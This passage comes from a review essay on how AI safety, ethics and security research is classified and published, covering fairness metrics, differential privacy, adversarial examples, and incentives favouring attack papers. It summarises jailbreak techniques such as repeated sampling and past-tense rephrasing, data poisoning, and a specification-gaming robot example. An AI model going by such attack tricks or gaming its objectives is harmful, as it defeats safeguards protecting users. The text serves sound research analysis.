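To find out why, Silva and Oduro matched papers across the two studies by title, conference and year. Roytburg and Miller's study included 5,446 papers from conferences that both studies covered, and 4,317 of these had a match. The table shows how the papers that Roytburg and Miller had classed as ethics, safety or explainability were sorted in the first stage of the newer classification.

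| Class in the older study | Papers | Ethics | Safety | Reliability | General machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 2,091 | 81.1% | 4.7% | 4.5% | 9.6% |
| Safety | 1,882 | 9.6% | 27.3% | 31.0% | 32.1% |
| Explainability | 344 | 18.3% | 19.2% | 44.5% | 18.0% |

The two studies agree on 81% of the ethics papers but on only 27% of the safety papers. Most of the disagreement comes from how they define safety. Roytburg and Miller told their language model that AI safety is about making sure that advanced systems are "robust, reliable, and behave as intended", and that it includes robustness and interpretability. Under that definition, a method that helps a classifier handle blurred photographs can count as safety research. Silva and Oduro's narrower definition puts the same method under reliability, and about 583 papers moved there for similar reasons.

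Another 604 or so papers went to general machine learning, and these look more like mistakes than differences of opinion. Silva and Oduro say that such papers use the vocabulary of safety in another sense. Their example is conservative reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from a fixed set of records and stays cautious about actions not covered by them. A paper on this topic would match a keyword search, and a language model might then fail to exclude it.

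Ethics was less of a problem because the two definitions are nearly the same. Both include bias, privacy and accountability. Roytburg and Miller gave their model the example of a paper on how hiring algorithms can perpetuate gender bias, which almost anyone would call an ethics paper. The focus of some conferences also helped. Silva and Oduro counted 96.6% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had kept from FAccT as ethics or safety papers, and 95.3% of those from AIES. They counted only 37.3% of those from NeurIPS, where a paper can be about anything in machine learning.

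The 27% makes the two classifications sound more opposed than they are. It starts from the broad class and asks how much of it the narrow class contains. Starting from the narrow class gives a different impression. The percentages in the table imply that Silva and Oduro screened in about 678 of the shared papers as safety, and that Roytburg and Miller had classed about 580 of them, or 86%, as safety or explainability. So the narrow class lies mostly inside the broad one. (The shared papers are all ones that Roytburg and Miller kept, so the comparison is silent about papers that their keywords missed.)

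Roytburg and Miller, unusually, measured how many relevant papers their keywords find. Out of 75 safety papers and 75 ethics papers taken from published surveys, the keywords found 68 of the safety papers (91%) and 60 of the ethics papers (80%). Dividing their totals by these rates gives about 3,170 safety papers and 3,700 ethics papers, which turns a near tie into a clear lead for ethics. Both rates are probably too high, because the keywords came from the same surveys as the test papers. But the lower rate for ethics is what one would expect if its vocabulary is less uniform than that of safety, which is also how Roytburg and Miller explain it.

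Roytburg and Miller's safety keywords include "jailbreaking", "prompt injection" and "red teaming", but no term for adversarial examples. Neither of their keyword lists has "membership inference" or "differential privacy". Papers on tricking image classifiers, or on the mathematics of private training, would be counted only if they used some other word on the lists. Their count therefore can't fill the gap that the reliability class leaves in the newer one.

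### Six-year totals and the most recent year

The balance changed a lot over the six years. Safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5% to 6.4% of all accepted papers. The sharpest rise was between 2023 and 2024, from 160 papers to 580. Ethics papers grew from 318 (just under 5%) to 1,213 (6.0%), somewhat faster than the conferences themselves, but still fell behind safety. Their share stayed at about 5–7% every year. Without the three ethics conferences, the gap in 2025 is wider, at 1,255 safety papers to 836 on ethics.

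The separate count of ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS papers shows nearly the same trend. Safety papers made up 1.5% of the total in 2023, 4.2% in 2024 and 6.1% in 2025. The share reached 8.3% at ICLR and ICML in 2026.

Fairness has the largest total over six years partly because it was already an established subject in 2020, when hardly anyone was publishing on the alignment of language models. If fairness made up close to 40% of ethics papers in 2025, it had roughly 485 that year, compared with about 417 on interpreting and understanding models. Fairness leads that work by more than two to one over the whole period, but its lead in 2025 was under 20% and may well have disappeared since.

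The make-up of safety research changed just as much. Three groups of subjects that cover attacking, testing and constraining models grew from 18% of safety papers in 2020 (about six papers) to 60% in 2025 (about 770). This is the strongest sign in the data of a rush towards attack research, but it's ambiguous because the groups also include alignment training. Silva and Oduro connect the shift with the spread of chatbots, which gave researchers systems to both jailbreak and align.

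### What kind of evidence the papers use

The second-stage model also recorded the kinds of evidence that each abstract mentions. An abstract can mention several kinds, so the columns don't add up to 100%.

| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Analysis of a model's internals | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Attacks | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
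| Data from participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |
| Deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Nearly all safety papers rely on an automated metric, which is a score that a program can compute, such as the percentage of harmful requests that a model refuses. Silva and Oduro stress that only about 24 of the 2,182 safety papers studied people and only about 9 audited a system. They see this as a failing in a field that claims to protect humanity.

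More than two thirds of ethics papers also rely on automated metrics, and only about one in ten studied people. Much of the fairness research at these conferences must therefore consist of computing a score on a dataset, as most safety research does, so researchers can evidently study bias without slow fieldwork with the people it affects. Audits of the kind a company would need before trusting a résumé screener are scarce in both safety and ethics research, with about 207 ethics papers reporting one in six years. The true number may be somewhat higher, since an abstract won't always mention an audit that takes up a page or two of the paper.

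## Why are attacks and privacy leaks easier to turn into research problems?

Security research needs an attacker, and this explains its focus on attacks and privacy leaks better than ease of measurement does, at least within the literature that calls itself security research. A common explanation is that researchers can define privacy and robustness (a model's ability to withstand changes to its input) with a formula and compute a score, while bias, alignment and explainability are too vague for that. This fits the early research on image classifiers and private statistics. It fits bias badly, because bias has several precise formulas, and it fails for jailbreaks, because researchers don't agree on when one has succeeded.

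### Adversarial examples

Suppose someone wants to alter a photograph of a cat so that a person still sees a cat but a classifier gives some other answer. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the attacker's task as:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ in S

Here x is the original photograph as a list of pixel values, y is the correct label, δ is the change to the pixels, S is the set of changes the attacker may make, and θ stands for the model's parameters. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. Among all inputs within a set distance of the original, the adversarial example is the one on which the model does worst. A typical S lets each pixel change by at most 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, so a pixel with the value 120 can take any value from 112 to 128.

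The defender uses the same expression, looking for the θ that makes this worst-case loss as small as possible on average over all photographs. Mądry and colleagues trained networks this way and attacked them with the strongest methods they had. Under these attacks, one network still labelled more than 89% of handwritten digits correctly, and another labelled 46% of small colour photographs correctly. They published their code and challenged other researchers to lower these accuracies.

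Even with a clear definition, finding the exact worst case is computationally intractable in most practical settings, so researchers bound it from both sides. An attack shows that the damage can be at least this bad, and a mathematical proof, called a certificate, shows that it can't be worse than some limit. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers later broke over 50 defences published at leading machine-learning venues. Because the target was exact, researchers had little room to argue about whether a defence had failed, and each failure gave someone a result to publish and a reason to try another defence.

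The score also attracted people who weren't worried about attackers. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, treats robustness partly as a measure of progress in machine learning, separate from ordinary accuracy. This is because tiny changes to an input that would hardly affect a person can reduce a model to random guessing.

Researchers got this exact target by leaving out part of the original problem. A real attacker doesn't have to keep changes to each pixel within 8 steps and could put a sticker on the object instead. Schwinn and colleagues note that defences that do well within the pixel limit can fail against simple colour changes, bad weather or objects designed to confuse the model.

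### Differential privacy

Differential privacy has an equally exact definition. A computation M satisfies it if, for every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and for every set S of possible results:

Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ

S and δ have different meanings here than in the formula for adversarial examples. M includes random noise, so the same data can give different results. In words, adding or removing one person's record can raise the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, plus a small allowance δ.

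If ε = 1 and δ = 0, then e^ε is about 2.72, so a result that had a 10% chance without your record has at most a 27.2% chance with it. With ε = 0.1, the factor is about 1.105, and the 10% can rise to only about 11%.

The formula also limits membership inference. The manager who suspects that an employee once applied to another company might start out thinking there is a 50% chance that the employee's résumé is in the training data. If the company trained its screener with ε = 1 and δ = 0, the screener's outputs can't justify more than 2.72 ÷ (1 + 2.72), or about 73%, confidence that it is. With ε = 0.1, the limit is 52.5%. These limits hold for every attack, including ones nobody has invented yet.

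NIST describes differential privacy as "a way of defining privacy in a mathematically rigorous manner", and large technology companies and the US Census Bureau have used it. Organisations still had trouble judging the claims of vendors, some of whom might promise that nobody could ever identify a person in the data. NIST therefore published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025). Differential privacy limits what an attacker can learn, but it doesn't make identification impossible. Each organisation also has to decide for itself how small ε, the parameter that sets this limit, should be.

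### Fairness has several formulas

Fairness measures are no less exact. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, studied COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. Suppose the tool labels everyone above a certain score "high-risk". Researchers can then ask for at least three kinds of equality between groups:

| Measure | What must be equal across groups |
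|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The share of people whom the tool labels high-risk |
| Equal error rates | The share of non-reoffenders whom the tool labels high-risk (the false-positive rate, FPR) and the share of reoffenders whom it labels low-risk (the false-negative rate, FNR) |
| Equal predictive value | The share of people labelled high-risk who do reoffend (the positive predictive value, PPV) |

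In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased, because Black defendants who didn't reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to get a high-risk label. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that its tool had equal predictive value. Both were correct. Chouldechova showed why with an identity that holds for any such tool:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

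Here p is the base rate, the share of the group that goes on to reoffend. The derivation starts with the reoffenders the tool catches, who make up p × (1 − FNR) of the group. For each correct high-risk label there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying the two gives the people wrongly labelled high-risk as a share of the group, and dividing by 1 − p turns that into a share of those who don't reoffend.

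Suppose the tool has a predictive value of 0.8 and a false-negative rate of 0.2 in two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group the base rate is 0.5, so 500 people reoffend and the tool catches 400 of them. Since 80% of its high-risk labels are correct, it also wrongly labels 100 of the 500 who don't reoffend, a false-positive rate of 0.20. In the second group the base rate is 0.2, so 200 people reoffend. The tool catches 160 of them and wrongly labels 40 of the 800 who don't reoffend, a false-positive rate of 0.05. A person who won't reoffend is therefore four times as likely to be wrongly labeled high-risk in the first group. The tool also fails demographic parity, because it labels 500 people high-risk in the first group and 200 in the second.

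The developers could try to lower the first group's false-positive rate to 0.05 as well, but then another measure has to change. If they keep the predictive value at 0.8, the identity means the false-negative rate must rise to 0.8, and the tool misses 400 of the 500 reoffenders. If they keep the false-negative rate at 0.2, the predictive value must rise to about 0.94, which requires a more accurate tool for that group and makes the predictive values unequal across groups.

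In the COMPAS data, which covered 6,150 Black and White defendants in one Florida county, the base rates of recidivism were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants. By the same identity, a tool with equal predictive value and equal false-negative rates for both groups would have had a false-positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White defendants.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves, before anyone divides people into high-risk and low-risk. One of their conditions is calibration within groups, which requires, for example, that about 30% of the people with a score of 30% reoffend in each group. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) counts this among the standard fairness metrics. The other two conditions are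 that reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, and that non-reoffenders have the same average score in both groups. All three can hold at once only if the tool predicts perfectly or the groups reoffend at the same rate, and they can nearly hold only if one of those situations is nearly true. Kleinberg and colleagues declined to recommend which condition to give up.

Someone has to choose a definition of fairness, and the choice depends on the application. Chouldechova considers demographic parity well suited to hiring, where the law may require it, but hard to justify for predicting crime. She also writes that fairness "is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

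Robustness and differential privacy also involve choices, such as a limit of 8 steps per pixel or a value of ε, but these are matters of degree. A classifier that withstands every change of up to 8 steps also withstands every change of up to 4, and a computation that satisfies differential privacy with ε = 1 also satisfies it with ε = 2. If two teams choose different settings, one of them has met a stricter standard. Fairness measures can't be ranked this way, because meeting one can rule out meeting another, and switching between them moves mistakes from one group of people to another. This helps explain why researchers could settle on 8 steps per pixel as a convention but not on a single definition of fairness.

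Disagreement doesn't necessarily reduce the number of papers, though. Researchers have proved that these measures are incompatible, and that result gives them plenty to work on, such as finding the most accurate tool that satisfies a given condition.

### Alignment and explainability have no answer key

Someone writes down the correct label for each photograph before a classifier is tested, but alignment has no equivalent. Qi and colleagues give the example of a robot that is told to achieve an environment free of messes and disables its own vision so that it can't find any. This fully satisfies the objective as written, so the designers can tell that something is wrong only because they know what they meant. If they could have written that down completely, they would have used it as the objective.

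Developers therefore work with a narrower target. They collect requests that the model should refuse and train it to be less likely to comply with them. Refusals are easy to count, but the count depends on the developer's policy as well as the model. Schwinn and colleagues point to a robustness benchmark that includes copyright, so a model that reproduces protected text can lose points. Some developers never trained their models to avoid this, so a poor score may reflect a different policy rather than a weak defence. Qi and colleagues also put fair treatment of minority groups under alignment, so a full alignment score would require a choice between fairness measures, which is still unresolved.

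Explainability is difficult to study because an explanation has to be true of the model and also make sense to a person. A complete record of a network's calculations would be true, but nobody could follow it. A one-sentence reason is easy to follow but may be false, and Roy and colleagues found unsupported reasons of this kind when they audited résumé screeners. Researchers can test whether people understand an explanation. It is harder to test whether the explanation is true, because that requires knowing the model's real reasons, which researchers are still trying to find.

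### Why security needs an attacker

A precise formula doesn't turn something into a security problem. Schwinn and colleagues define robustness in a general form, as the largest change in the output that an attacker can cause:

δ*(x) = the maximum of d(f(x), f(x̃)) over all x̃ in C(x)

In this formula f(x) is the model's output for the input x, C(x) is the set of altered versions of x that the attacker may use, and d is the distance between two outputs. Now let x be a résumé, and let C(x) contain the same résumé with other names at the top. The formula then describes a test for bias, very like the one that Gao and colleagues gave to 14 language models. (Gao and colleagues reported an average gap over thousands of pairs, not the worst case. The average can be close to zero even if the model often treats the two names differently, as long as it favours each about equally often.)

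The same mathematics covers an attack and a bias test that changes an applicant's name, but a security researcher would normally recognise only the attack as part of the field. A threat model describes an attacker, and the bias test has none because nobody chooses the name to fool the model.

An attacker also changes what counts as a result. Qi and colleagues explain that a failure that happens by accident one time in a million might happen every time once an attacker knows how to cause it. Security researchers therefore care about the worst case, and a single successful attack can largely discredit a defence. Bias results are seldom as decisive, because someone still has to decide how large a gap between groups is too large.

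Security researchers can also put off asking how much harm a failure does. Critics of jailbreak research often say that a chatbot's instructions for building a bomb are too naive to be dangerous. Qi and colleagues answer that the developers meant the model's safeguards to hold, so breaking them is a security failure even if the harm is small. They defend this approach as preparation for more capable models, whose answers may be dangerous. Fairness researchers have less room to put off the question, because a difference between groups matters to them for its effect on people, and they disagree about which differences are unfair.

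Bias appears in security papers mainly when somebody deliberately causes it, or as a side effect of a defence. Tuovinen and Halunen gave the example of an attacker poisoning data to make a system biased. They also searched public databases for incidents involving AI vulnerabilities, and counted only those in which someone had deliberately exploited a weakness. A résumé screener that learned to favour White names from a company's genuine hiring records would not qualify, but the same screener, making the same decisions, could qualify if a saboteur had planted those records.

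*AI Security Map* (Kato, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025) tries to widen the field but has the same limit. It includes fairness and explainability, but mainly as qualities that suffer when an attack compromises a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, the traditional concerns of information security. It also covers harm from people who misuse a working system. A screening model trained on genuine but skewed records involves neither an attack nor misuse, so it has no obvious place on the map.

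Not every definition of a vulnerability requires an attacker. The AI Vulnerability Database uses a definition so broad that it would cover a biased screener, and the database has an entry on ChatGPT failing to follow instructions about word choice. Tuovinen and Halunen think entries like this are only loosely connected to security, though they concede that whether someone could exploit a failure depends on how people use the system.

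### When a jailbreak succeeds

Precise scoring doesn't seem to be the main attraction of attack research, because researchers study jailbreaks even though they are hard to score. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that attacks on language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the older attacks on classifiers. An attack on a classifier succeeds if a small change to the input produces the wrong label, whereas a jailbreak succeeds if the output is "harmful", which has no formal definition. The size of the change doesn't help define a jailbreak, because a model should never give the harmful answer, whatever the prompt.

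Early studies searched the output for certain phrases. Later ones used another language model to judge it. Schwinn and colleagues cite tests from 2024 in which such judges were often only slightly more accurate than random guessing. Today's judges may well be better, but even a good judge needs a definition of what it should detect.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examined the attack success rate, the usual score in this research, and found that studies seldom define success and often count it in ways that can't be compared. One study reported success rates of 89% for a new jailbreak method and 31% for an older one. It had generated 392 answers to each harmful request with the new method and kept the one that looked most harmful, but generated only one answer with the older method. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance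 of at least one success in 392 attempts is about 98%, so much of the difference could come from the number of attempts.

Chouldechova and colleagues then tried repetition alone. They sent 160 requests, 50 times each and without any jailbreak, to Llama 2 7B Chat, a Meta model that had seemed relatively safe. With a setting that makes the answers very random, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In the study that supplied the requests, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had reached 88% on this model, and many had stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is rough, but it casts doubt on how much the more elaborate methods add.

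Some of the requests weren't harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten requests that were supposed to violate OpenAI's policy on political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that one clearly did, seven were borderline and two clearly did not.

Even a fairly accurate judge can make one system look safer than another when attacks succeed equally often on both. Suppose attacks succeed half the time on each system, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. If it catches 90% of the successes on the first system and wrongly counts 30% of the failures as successes, the measured success rate will be 60%. If it catches 76% of the successes on the second system and wrongly counts 16% of the failures, the measured rate will be 46%.

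Chouldechova and colleagues say the same approach applies to tests for stereotyping, another concept that people define in different ways. The problem therefore affects both bias and jailbreak benchmarks and gives researchers no reason to prefer one to the other.

Language models have also made privacy harder to measure. To test membership inference on a small classifier, researchers take a known training set, hold back some similar records, and check whether the attack can tell the two groups apart. Large language models make this difficult because developers rarely publish the training data, which are full of near-copies. Rando and colleagues point out that a model could know much of the plot of *Harry Potter* from reviews and Wikipedia even if it was never trained on the book. Researchers also can't afford to retrain such a model without one record to see what changes.

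Rando et al. and Schwinn et al. want researchers to return to narrower problems. Schwinn et al. suggest testing whether an attack can make a model use slurs, which a program can detect easily, or reveal a hidden key. They admit that this could widen the gap between research and real threats. In one study they cite, putting a harmful request in the past tense was enough to jailbreak most leading models, and people discovered this rather than automated attacks. Rando et al. accept that attacks on vaguely defined problems are worth publishing when the potential harm is clear and immediate, but they want authors to state whether they aim for practical security or scientific understanding.

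### How much measurability explains

Singh and Gupta found sharp growth in papers on language-model vulnerabilities in 2024 and 2025, even though the main target of attack research had changed from image classifiers to chatbots. If exact definitions attracted researchers, that change should have slowed attack research.

A comparison within language-model security also counts against the explanation. Rando and colleagues list seven difficulties that a research area can have, such as defining success, limiting the attacker and reproducing results. Jailbreaks have six of them and membership inference has three. Membership inference is therefore the better-defined problem, yet jailbreaks are at the centre of Singh and Gupta's keyword map instead. This evidence is only suggestive because the map doesn't count papers.

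The counts from the large conferences are stronger evidence against this explanation. Silva and Oduro found almost twice as many papers on fairness as on privacy, although privacy has an agreed mathematical definition and fairness has several conflicting ones. Interpretability was the largest subject in safety research, although it has no set of correct answers to check results against.

A weaker version of the explanation could still be true. Researchers may not need an exact definition, only a number that a program can easily compute. An attack success rate is such a number, even if it isn't a valid measure, and so is the gap in interview invitations between Black and White names. This would help explain why both safety and ethics papers so often rely on automated metrics and so rarely study people or audit deployed systems. It can't explain a preference for attacks over bias, because both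 have such numbers.

Exact definitions may have mattered more at the beginning. The pixel limit gave researchers a shared problem and let teams check each other's claims. Many habits of attack research formed around it, including breaking each new defence. Researchers could have kept these habits when they moved on to chatbots, even though they no longer had an exact score. This explanation is plausible and fits Rando and colleagues' account of the field's history, but it would be hard to test.

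The requirement that a security problem involve an attacker better explains why papers that call themselves security research rarely study bias. This explanation is partly a matter of definition, because it describes what security researchers count as their subject, so it cannot show that anyone neglects bias. It also does not explain why jailbreak papers multiplied so quickly. That growth probably has more to do with the release of chatbots that anyone could try to break, and perhaps with what reviewers reward.

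## Do publication incentives favour papers that demonstrate an attack?

Publication incentives at security conferences probably do favour papers that demonstrate an attack, but the evidence is indirect because it comes from published papers rather than from reviewers' decisions. In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Zhang (2026) counted more papers on attacking AI systems than on defending them, and argued that the field rewards researchers more for finding weaknesses than for fixing them. If Zhang is right, this helps explain why attacks are so prominent in AI security, but not why bias is missing, because a paper showing that a system is biased also reports a weakness.

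### Counting attacks and defences

Zhang counted 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, or 1.24 attack papers for every defence paper, in the bibliographies of 16 systematization papers, each of which reviews and organises the existing work on one security problem. Zhang labelled each cited paper by its main contribution. A paper counted as an attack if it mainly finds, improves or tests a way to exploit a weakness, and as a defence if it mainly prevents, detects or limits such exploitation. The count excludes duplicates, surveys, benchmarks and papers with no dominant contribution.

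The ratio of attack papers to defence papers depends heavily on which reviews are in the sample. One review, on attacks by people who can query a model but can't see inside it, cites 172 attack papers and 5 defence papers. Another, on mathematical proofs that a classifier will withstand small changes to its input, cites 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers. The ratio across all 16 bibliographies, counting duplicates, is 1.40. It falls to 1.10 without the first review and rises to 1.92 without the second. Zhang points out that the reviews most weighted towards attacks each cover one kind of attack, while defence-heavy reviews tend to cover one kind of defence. Twelve of the 16 reviews cite more attacks than defences (Zhang writes 11, but it is 12 by the listed counts), which may partly reflect which subjects people choose to review.

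Zhang then counted the attack and defence papers in 21 other surveys (the appendix lists 24) on subjects such as deepfakes, speech recognition and model stealing. Zhang calculated the ratio of attack to defence papers for 15 of them, and the average was 2.15.

Averaging the surveys' ratios exaggerates the imbalance. If one survey cites five attacks and one defence and another cites the reverse, they cite six of each in total, but their attack-to-defence ratios, 5 and 0.2, average 2.6. Pooling the papers from Zhang's 15 surveys gives 627 attacks and 374 defences, a ratio of 1.68. Zhang's table gives no ratio for another survey, on making models forget some of their training data, which has 14 attacks and 68 defences. Including it lowers the pooled ratio to 1.45.

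The clearest pattern is in where the papers cited by the 16 reviews appeared:

| Venue | Attack papers per defence paper |
|---|---|
| All security venues | 2.10 (189 to 90) |
| USENIX Security | 3.50 |
| IEEE S&P | 3.00 |
| NDSS | 2.33 |
| ACM CCS | 1.95 |
| All AI venues | 1.12 (332 to 297) |
| ICLR | 0.95 |
| ICML | 0.84 |
| NeurIPS | 0.82 |
| AAAI | 0.71 |
| CVPR (computer vision) | 4.64 |
| ICCV (computer vision) | 10.00 |
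| ECCV (computer vision) | 17.00 |

All four leading security conferences lean towards attacks, so Zhang thinks the cause is a norm across security research rather than the habits of one committee. The four general machine-learning conferences lean slightly towards defences. The figures for ICCV and ECCV probably rest on one or two defence papers each, but CVPR also leans strongly towards attacks. Zhang links this to the long influence of adversarial examples on computer vision.

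These figures can't separate the preferences of reviewers from the choices of authors. Zhang's ratio is the product of three others:

cited ratio = submission ratio × acceptance ratio × citation ratio

Each term compares attacks with defences. If authors submit 200 attack papers and 100 defence papers, and reviewers accept a tenth of each, the conference publishes 20 attacks and 10 defences even though the reviewers have no preference. The submission ratio could also reflect incentives, since authors who expect reviewers to be hard on defences may write fewer of them, but it could equally reflect what researchers find interesting.

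The count also provides little information about recent years. Attack papers began to outnumber defence papers around 2016, and the gap was largest in 2021. It narrowed after 2022, when most jailbreak research was published, but Zhang attributes the narrowing to the delay before new papers appear in reviews.

### Why an attack may be easier to publish

Zhang's first explanation is that each new model gives researchers something new to attack. They can write a new paper by applying a known method to a new target, whereas a new defence has to keep working after other people try to break it.

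Membership inference is Zhang's example. After OpenAI released its GPT models, researchers rushed to try such attacks on language models. In *SoK*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) found at least ten new methods from 2024 alone. Researchers seldom knew exactly what was in the training data, so most of these studies treated older texts from sources that developers commonly use as likely members, and texts published after training ended as non-members. Two studies that introduced this design appeared at ICLR and USENIX Security in 2024 and reported scores of up to 0.8, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

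But older and newer texts differ in ways that have nothing to do with the model. Meeus and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell members from non-members by the words they contained, without using the language model. On six datasets of this kind, the classifier often did better than the published attacks. The attacks may therefore have been detecting when a text was written. Meeus and colleagues had written one of the two studies that introduced the design, so they were partly correcting their own work.

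*AttenMIA* (2026) and *G-Drift MIA* (2026) each propose another way to infer membership from a language model, and the second cites the critique. These later methods may have been tested better, but the subject clearly still attracts papers.

The second explanation is that an attack needs to succeed only once, while readers expect a defence to hold across models, datasets and attackers. Zhang cites a review of gradient inversion attacks, which reconstruct a person's data from the updates that person sends during federated learning. These attacks tend to work best when each update comes from a single record, which is much easier for the attacker than a realistic setting. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) makes a similar criticism of jailbreak studies, because one attack method can have many variants and the success rate of one reveals little about the rest.

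Reviewers aren't always stricter with defences, though. Schwinn and colleagues reported that researchers later broke more than 50 defences, and reviewers had accepted those as well as the membership inference attacks with flawed tests.

The broken defences fit Zhang's third explanation better. A defence paper claims that a method withstands the attacks its authors tried, and a later attack can defeat that method. An attack paper can remain useful evidence of how a system fails, even after developers fix it. Zhang thinks this makes attacks seem like discoveries and defences like temporary repairs. Defences can also interfere with one another, which gives reviewers more to ask about.

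Cost matters too. Researchers have shown that they can recover a neural network from physical signals, such as a chip's power use, with fairly ordinary laboratory equipment. A university group can do this but would struggle to develop the redesigned hardware that may be needed to prevent it.

Finally, companies may build defences and keep them private. A review of attacks that copy models from phones and other devices reported that its authors were "not aware of industry defense solutions" for several kinds of threat. Unlike the other explanations, this one would mean that defences are less scarce than they look.

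Zhang infers all these explanations from comments in the 16 reviews and from the counts, and did not interview reviewers or compare accepted papers with rejected ones.

### What reviewers report

Interviews with reviewers offer some indirect support. For *Flawed, but like democracy we don't have a better system*, Soneji, Kokulu and colleagues (2022) interviewed 21 people who had selected papers for leading security conferences. Nineteen said they look for novelty, though they disagreed about what it means. The interviewees named 16 criteria for judging papers and 52 "red flags" that lead them to reject one. Two said reviewers may look for reasons to reject. This would probably hurt papers on defences more than papers on attacks, since a claim of protection is easier to object to than a demonstrated failure. But the study didn't compare the two, and the most common complaint was that decisions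 on middling papers are close to random.

On the blog Computer Architecture Today, Simha Sethumadhavan of Columbia University describes an imaginary "Rev. B" who rejects any defence that has a weakness, fails against the strongest attackers or may not last until the next conference. He replies that builders design houses to keep out petty thieves, not to survive a nuclear attack, and that a cheap defence against weaker attackers can be worthwhile. The caricature closely matches Zhang's account. However, Sethumadhavan, who has sat on nearly twenty programme committees, says that no reviewer is entirely like this, although some show traces of it. He was also writing about computer systems in general.

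One reviewer's account of the 2026 IEEE S&P conference suggests that finding a vulnerability is not enough to get a paper accepted. In *Reviewing at S&P 2026*, the reviewer reports reading 20 papers, of which the conference accepted 2. Overall, it accepted 253 of 1,995 submissions, about one in eight. Many of the 20 papers reported real, previously unknown vulnerabilities, but the conference rejected most of these because they lacked a precise research question, a clear threat model or a sound method. One of the two accepted papers was also weak in these respects, but the committee accepted it because its vulnerabilities were so serious. This suggests that a severe enough attack can make up for other faults, though the account covers one person's experience of security papers in general and does not compare attacks with defences.

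### Does AI security need more defence papers?

Some researchers think conferences should keep rewarding attacks. *Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures* (2024) argues for stricter ways to measure attacks on anonymised data, and acknowledges that these would make many attacks look less serious. It urges conferences not to reject novel attacks for that reason. It reasons that a low-risk attack may inspire a dangerous one later, and that researchers need a stronger incentive than criminals to find the dangerous one first. Zhang doesn't dispute the value of such work or ask for fewer attack papers.

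A more direct objection is that a young field has to understand threats before it can defend against them, because defences built too early might protect against the wrong thing. Attack research can also show that a threat is smaller than people thought, as one of the federated learning reviews did. Zhang replies that researchers have studied adversarial examples, membership inference and model copying for years, and that the gap between attacks and defences grew from 2017 to 2022 when it should have been closing. But the gap could also come from the field adding new kinds of target, which would create many small areas that are each still new.

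Research on robots controlled by large AI models is a useful check, because nearly all of it dates from 2024 or later. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) lists 58 papers on attacks and 61 on defences. Defence papers outnumbered attack papers 38 to 27 from 2023 to 2025, but attack papers led 30 to 23 in 2026 up to mid-August. Researchers in this area evidently didn't wait until the threats were fully catalogued before working on defences. The survey defines defence broadly, though, and includes monitors that detect when a robot has failed at a task for any reason, so some of the work it counts prevents accidents and doesn't address attackers.

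The other objection is that AI security has enough defences, but organisations don't use them because they slow systems down, reduce accuracy or require new hardware. If so, more papers would do little good. Zhang accepts that this may be true in some areas and therefore wants support for deployment, maintenance and sharing lessons between companies, as well as for research. Zhang still wants defences published because outsiders can't check or build on protections that a company keeps to itself. Zhang doesn't propose a specific change to conferences or funding, and calls that an open question.

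### Too many jailbreak papers?

In a July 2025 talk at an ICML workshop on data in generative models, *How (not) to hack AI?*, Ivan Evtimov argued that one kind of attack research had taken over "a disproportionate part of the literature". In this approach, a program searches for the prompt most likely to break a model. That made sense for image classifiers, because a person can't easily find the right pixels to change, but people can write jailbreaks by hand. Evtimov says that researchers have mostly ignored attackers who gradually get past a chatbot's refusals over several messages, although such attackers are very common.

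He also criticises how benchmarks score attacks. Developers have trained newer models to refuse less often, but many benchmarks still count an answer as a successful attack even when the developer's current policy allows it. He thinks privacy research has a similar problem, because whether a model reveals something a user told it in confidence now matters more than whether it repeats its training data. The talk's abstract gives no counts, so "disproportionate" is his judgement.

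In *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, a blog post presented at the ICLR conference, Javier Rando puts much of the blame on how researchers choose projects. He compares jailbreak research to the ImageNet competition, in which teams competed for small gains on the same set of images. A typical paper varies a known method and reports a success rate 5% higher. Rando observes that researchers still test models with an early automated method instead of its slightly better successors, which suggests that the improvements had little use. He wants authors to look for new kinds of vulnerability in systems that their developers claim are secure. Some colleagues replied that incremental papers train people who may later make breakthroughs. Rando largely agrees but thinks those people could learn on more promising problems.

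Attacks are usually scored by how often they succeed. *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment* (2026) found that an attack's success rate against an undefended model was only weakly related to how much the model's safety improved when its developers used the attack to strengthen it. A researcher who aims for the highest success rate, as a competitive conference encourages, may therefore produce an attack of little use to defenders.

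### Would the same incentives hold back work on bias and alignment?

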